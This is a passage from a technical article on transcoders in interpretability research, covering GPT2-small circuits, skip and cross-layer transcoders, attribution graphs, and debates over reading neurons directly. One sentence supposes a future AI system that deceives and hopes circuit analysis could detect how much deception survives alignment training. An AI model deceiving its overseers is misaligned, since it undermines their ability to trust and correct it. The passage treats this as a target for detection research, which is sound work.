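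When Dunefsky and colleagues added the 24th most important feature, number 5315, performance dropped sharply. The other features they examined favored some years over others, but this one raised every year's score about equally. They suggested that this might explain the drop. The explanation seems incomplete, since adding the same amount to every year's score doesn't change which years score higher.

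Without feature 5315, a handful of transcoder features recovered most of the original model's performance, while the same result required many neurons. The smaller set is much easier to study. However, Dunefsky and colleagues removed the feature after seeing that it hurt performance, so the improved result shows what went wrong but isn't a fair test of the transcoder. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* used the same task to study cross-layer transcoders, a later variant.

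### What the weights reveal about general behavior

Dunefsky and colleagues claim that transcoders are useful mainly because the input-invariant connections describe a model's general behavior. In an appendix to the post, they checked how well these connections predict which features matter on real text. They chose a feature in a later layer and ranked the features of an earlier layer by the strength of their connections to it in the weights. They then ranked the same earlier features by their average contribution to it over a dataset and counted how many appeared near the top of both lists.

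| Connection in GPT2-small | Shared among top 10 | Shared among top 20 | Shared among top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 to a layer 5 feature | 60% | 50% | 44% |
| Layer 2 to a layer 8 feature | 30% | 25% | 14% |

Dunefsky and colleagues considered the weights a decent guide. Each transcoder has more than 20,000 features, so two unrelated lists would almost never overlap, and even a 30% overlap is far better than chance. But in the second case, someone relying on the weights alone would have missed seven of the ten features that contributed most on real text. The researchers checked only two cases, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

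The formula explains why the lists can differ. A feature with a strong connection can contribute less on average than one with a weaker connection if it is active less often. The weights show what an earlier feature does to a later one whenever it is active, but not how often it is active, so one still has to run the model on text to learn what usually drives the later feature. How far these results apply to the original model depends on how accurate the transcoders are.

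The connections in the weights are also much less sparse than the connections on any one input, because many early features could affect a given later feature but only a few are active at a time. Dunefsky once tried to make the weight connections sparser by training a transcoder with a penalty that pushed each of its features to connect to only a few SAE features. The resulting transcoder features were often polysemantic, and Dunefsky put the idea aside.

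### Limits and hopes

The only disadvantage of transcoders compared with SAEs that Dunefsky and colleagues identified in the post was that training requires activations from both sides of the MLP layer. They thought the two were about equally unfaithful to the model, but didn't know whether both failed in the same ways. Like observable propagation, their circuits didn't explain why a head attends where it does. They also wondered whether circuits in larger models would become too dense to follow.

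Dunefsky and colleagues left open whether SAEs and transcoders find the "ground-truth features" in the data, and whether such features exist at all. A feature's examples can show a clear pattern even if the feature is a product of the training method. The accuracy tests don't settle this, because different sets of features might reproduce the same layer about equally well.

They were nevertheless very optimistic about transcoders. In the near term, they hoped that tracing the causes and effects of a gender-bias feature would help researchers predict the side effects of removing it. More ambitiously, they hoped that if a future AI system had a feature that seemed to control deception, circuit analysis might show whether that feature was responsible for all of the system's deception or only some of it, and how much deception remained after alignment training.

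## How other researchers have used and tested transcoders

Since 2024, researchers have applied transcoders to models much larger than GPT2-small, and some now doubt that circuit tracing needs them. The original GPT2-small transcoders are on Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can look up a model's features and the text that activates them.

### A larger comparison with SAEs

Dunefsky and colleagues had rated 100 features by hand and found transcoders and SAEs about equally interpretable. In early 2025, Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose of the research group EleutherAI compared the two on a larger scale in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*. The language model Llama 3.1 70B read 40 passages that activated a feature and wrote a description of the feature. It then used the description to judge which of 100 other passages activated the feature; half of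 them did. The detection score is the accuracy of these judgments, averaged over about 500 features.

They also introduced the skip transcoder, which adds a matrix *W*ₛ that acts directly on the input:

SkipTC(*x*) = *W*ₐ*z* + *W*ₛ*x* + *b*ₐ

With 32 features active, an ordinary transcoder's output can respond to small changes in at most 32 independent directions of the input. An MLP layer usually responds to many more. The extra matrix models the linear part of the layer's behavior, so the features can model the rest.

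| Model | Detection score, SAE | Detection score, skip transcoder | Rise in loss, SAE | Rise in loss, skip transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 70.2% | 80.9% | 1.10% | 0.73% |
| Pythia-410M | 72.7% | 83.8% | 0.49% | 0.43% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 71.7% | 79.4% | 1.50% | 1.00% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 75.8% | 79.6% | 1.60% | 0.53% |

All the networks in the table had 32 active features at a time. On Pythia-160M, the ordinary transcoder's detection score was 78.7%, so most of the gain in interpretability didn't depend on the skip connection. But the ordinary transcoder raised the loss by 1.23%, slightly more than the SAE, so the gain in accuracy did depend on it. With 64 active features, the ordinary transcoder raised the loss by 1.46%, compared with 0.79% for the SAE. Dunefsky and colleagues had found ordinary transcoders at least as accurate as SAEs, but on other models and with a different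 training method.

A researcher can trace a feature back through *W*ₛ by matrix algebra, as with an OV circuit. But the matrix isn't divided into features, so the part of the computation that passes through it has no feature labels. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose left interpreting it to later work. They expected skip transcoders to be better for circuit analysis but did not test this.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

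The most prominent use of transcoders is at Anthropic. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues describe a method for drawing a graph of the steps a model takes to reach its next token. They tested it on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They write that their graphs use essentially the same core logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, extended to a new kind of transcoder.

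In a per-layer transcoder, the kind Dunefsky and colleagues used, each feature contributes to the output of a single MLP layer. In a cross-layer transcoder, a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. It has a separate decoder vector for each. If *z*₁, *z*₂ and *z*₃ are the feature activations at the first three layers, the estimated output of the third MLP layer is:

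*ŷ*₃ = *W*₁₃*z*₁ + *W*₂₃*z*₂ + *W*₃₃*z*₃

Here *W*₁₃ holds the decoder vectors from the first layer's features to the third layer's output. Training fits all the layers at once. Cross-layer transcoders give shorter circuits because, when several MLP layers in a row strengthen the same concept, they can use a single feature where per-layer transcoders tend to show a chain of near-identical ones. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

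Ameisen and colleagues replaced every MLP layer with the transcoder and called the result the replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the replacement model's top prediction matched the original's on 50% of a varied set of prompts, a higher rate than with per-layer transcoders. They excluded prompts where the original was wrong or more than 80% confident, which made the test harder than ordinary text would be.

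A 50% match is too loose for studying a particular answer, so they also build a local replacement model for each prompt. It keeps the attention weights and LayerNorm's rescaling fixed at their values in the original model, and adds a correction at each layer for the transcoder's error. By construction, its output then exactly equals the original's, because, as *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out, the error terms absorb whatever the transcoders fail to capture.

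An attribution graph maps the local replacement model. Its nodes are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the candidate outputs. As in the 2024 formula, the weight of a connection between two features is the earlier feature's activation times a second factor. Here that factor is a sum over every linear route from the earlier feature's decoder vectors to the later feature's encoder vector, including routes through attention heads. Error nodes have no incoming connections, so a trace that reaches one ends there.

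In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph has three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each path runs through features that promote the word's first letter in the right position, then to features that promote "DAG". "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it matters mainly by changing which tokens the attention heads attend to, an effect their graphs leave out, as Dunefsky's did.

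Dunefsky and colleagues had wondered whether circuits in larger models would be too dense to follow. Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections. Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential nodes, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold while losing 20% of the behavior explained. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, and people have to group similar features by hand to make sense of it.

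They also found that connections studied in the weights alone, without a prompt, were often harder to interpret than attribution graphs, which complicates the claim that these input-invariant connections are the main attraction of transcoders. They blame interference between unrelated features, whose vectors can still have a sizable dot product. Studying the weights alone did work for the circuits that add small numbers.

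Others have since adapted transcoders. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) trains them to reproduce only the difference between the MLP layers of a base model and those of its reasoning version, so that the features describe what the extra training changed. In *Tracing Feature Circuits*, nuppal (2026) extends the replacement to GPT-2's attention layers, with separate sparse features for the token that attends and the token attended to. Anthropic's interpretability team, meanwhile, has moved away from trying to decompose whole models into parts. It now favors research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, according to Lindsey (2026) in *Interpretability team priorities update*.

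### Matching outputs and matching mechanisms

Some later replacement models match their originals much more closely than Anthropic's did. In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026), a replacement for a model with 0.6 billion parameters predicted the same next token 98.7% of the time, although the prompts came from the specific tasks under study. *DifFRACT* (2026) reports replacing all 32 MLPs of the image generator FLUX.1[schnell] with transcoders, without error corrections, and getting qualitatively the same images. Results for image recognition were weaker. In *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026), both per-layer and cross-layer transcoders stayed close to the original when they replaced only late layers, but did worse when they replaced every layer.

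*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out, however, that comparing outputs is a behavioral test, so it can't distinguish between two mechanisms that behave alike. Interventions on the original model are more informative. Claude 3.5 Haiku normally completes a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas with "Austin". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the activity of its "Texas" features with that of "California" features, the original model answered "Sacramento". If the transcoder's description of the computation had been badly wrong, the predicted change probably wouldn't have appeared. Ameisen and colleagues found that the results of such experiments generally agreed with their graphs, with some deviations.

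Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) ran the most detailed test so far in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*. Shabalin had also worked on the favorable 2025 comparison. The two examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features were close copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with those of the same neuron. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, neuron features made up 6% to 37% of all features, depending on model size, but accounted for 58% to 83% of feature activations. They were rare in early layers.

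Shabalin and Piotrowski then compared how the transcoder and the MLP layer respond to small changes in their input. A layer's Jacobian is the matrix that gives the effect of a tiny change in each input number on each output number. A transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term per active feature, which for a ReLU transcoder is:

Σ *d*ᵢ*e*ᵢᵀ

If the features describe the layer's real computation, this sum should resemble the layer's Jacobian. In a late layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the two was about 0.3. The neuron features alone also gave about 0.3, while all the other features together gave only about 0.05.

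Sparsity partly explains the low total of 0.3, since keeping only the most active original neurons gives a similar or somewhat better result. The gap between 0.3 and 0.05 is harder to dismiss, and suggests that features unlike any neuron help to reproduce the layer's output without reflecting how the layer computes it. But the test covers only very small changes, and Dunefsky and Chlenski's work on GELU-2L had shown that predictions from a gradient can be wrong for larger ones. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that they did not measure faithfulness under interventions.

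They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each transcoder had about a million features, only about 22,000 had a close match in the other run, and nearly half of those were neuron features. The layer has 20,480 neurons, counting positive and negative activations separately. Dunefsky and colleagues had left open whether transcoders find "ground-truth features". This result is evidence that most of a large transcoder's features are not ground-truth features, because a feature that depends on the random starting weights is unlikely to be the one correct description of what the model does.

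The same study also has evidence for transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, using 1,500 phrases from web text. For 75.6% of the phrases, the strongest example of the best transcoder feature contained the phrase, compared with close to 0% for neurons. In another case, Gemma 3 4B used three polysemantic neurons while translating the Russian word for "red", and transcoder features that each combined two to four neurons represented "red" more cleanly. It is uncertain whether such combinations function as units in the model.

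The clearest sign that transcoders can recover a real mechanism comes from arithmetic. Other researchers had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in one layer. Transcoders for that layer contained features matching these neurons, and removing those features' contributions cut the model's accuracy at addition from 94.3% to 30.6%. However, the result is weaker support for transcoders than it first appears, because the important features were the ones that copied neurons.

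Cross-layer transcoders may have a further problem. In two public examples, the more a feature wrote to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski call this preliminary, but it may mean that the shortcuts that make Anthropic's graphs easier to read are partly absent from the original model. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one proposed remedy for unfaithful transcoders in general, which is to penalize differences between the two Jacobians during training.

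### The case for reading neurons directly

Researchers turned to SAEs and transcoders because single neurons seemed to mix too many concepts to interpret. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this premise is mostly wrong. Cammarata had helped produce some of the original evidence for superposition, including a circuit in an image model in which a car feature seemed to be spread across dog neurons. Cammarata now says that nothing later in the network uses that combination of neurons, so the network wasn't storing the car there.

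On this account, most apparent mixing arises because neurons come to detect things related to what they already detected. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata took each neuron's positive and negative activations separately and estimated that about 90% had one main job and roughly 7% had two related jobs. Cammarata says these figures depend on how weak an activation one counts and on what counts as one job.

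In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reached a related conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which they wrote through Anthropic's fellowship program. They looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active both for the password cracker John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs look unrelated, but the neuron adds "John" to the output in both cases. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the cases they sampled.

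These findings would weaken the argument that researchers must replace neurons with learned features before tracing a circuit, but they would not undermine the tracing method itself. In a model like GPT2-small, a neuron's input weights and output vector correspond to a transcoder feature's encoder and decoder vectors, so the 2024 formula can also calculate one neuron's contribution to another. The result is exact when LayerNorm's rescaling is held fixed, because no trained substitute replaces the MLP layer. Ameisen and colleagues also say that their graphs can use neurons, though they got better results with cross-layer transcoders.

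One problem with neurons is that so many are active at once. In the greater-than circuit, a few transcoder features performed the function of many neurons. Newer studies disagree about how serious this problem is. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAEs. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, studied a Qwen model that sends each token to a few groups of neurons called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts raised the loss by only 2.9%.

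*LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply by inneratom-ai (2026), applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Anthropic's cross-layer transcoders had on the order of a hundred active features per token, but they reproduced the original model far less accurately. A graph with hundreds of thousands of neurons per token would be unreadable without heavy pruning, so a compact approximation could still be useful even if each neuron has a clear meaning.

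Transcoders may also help researchers study what activates a neuron. Shone and Dunlap's result concerns what a neuron adds at one moment, and the "John" neuron still responds to two very different subjects. In Gemma 3 4B, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that a typical neuron feature was active in a subset of the contexts that activated its matching neuron, and only about a third as often. That narrower feature may be the more convenient unit for finding out which of several causes activated a neuron.
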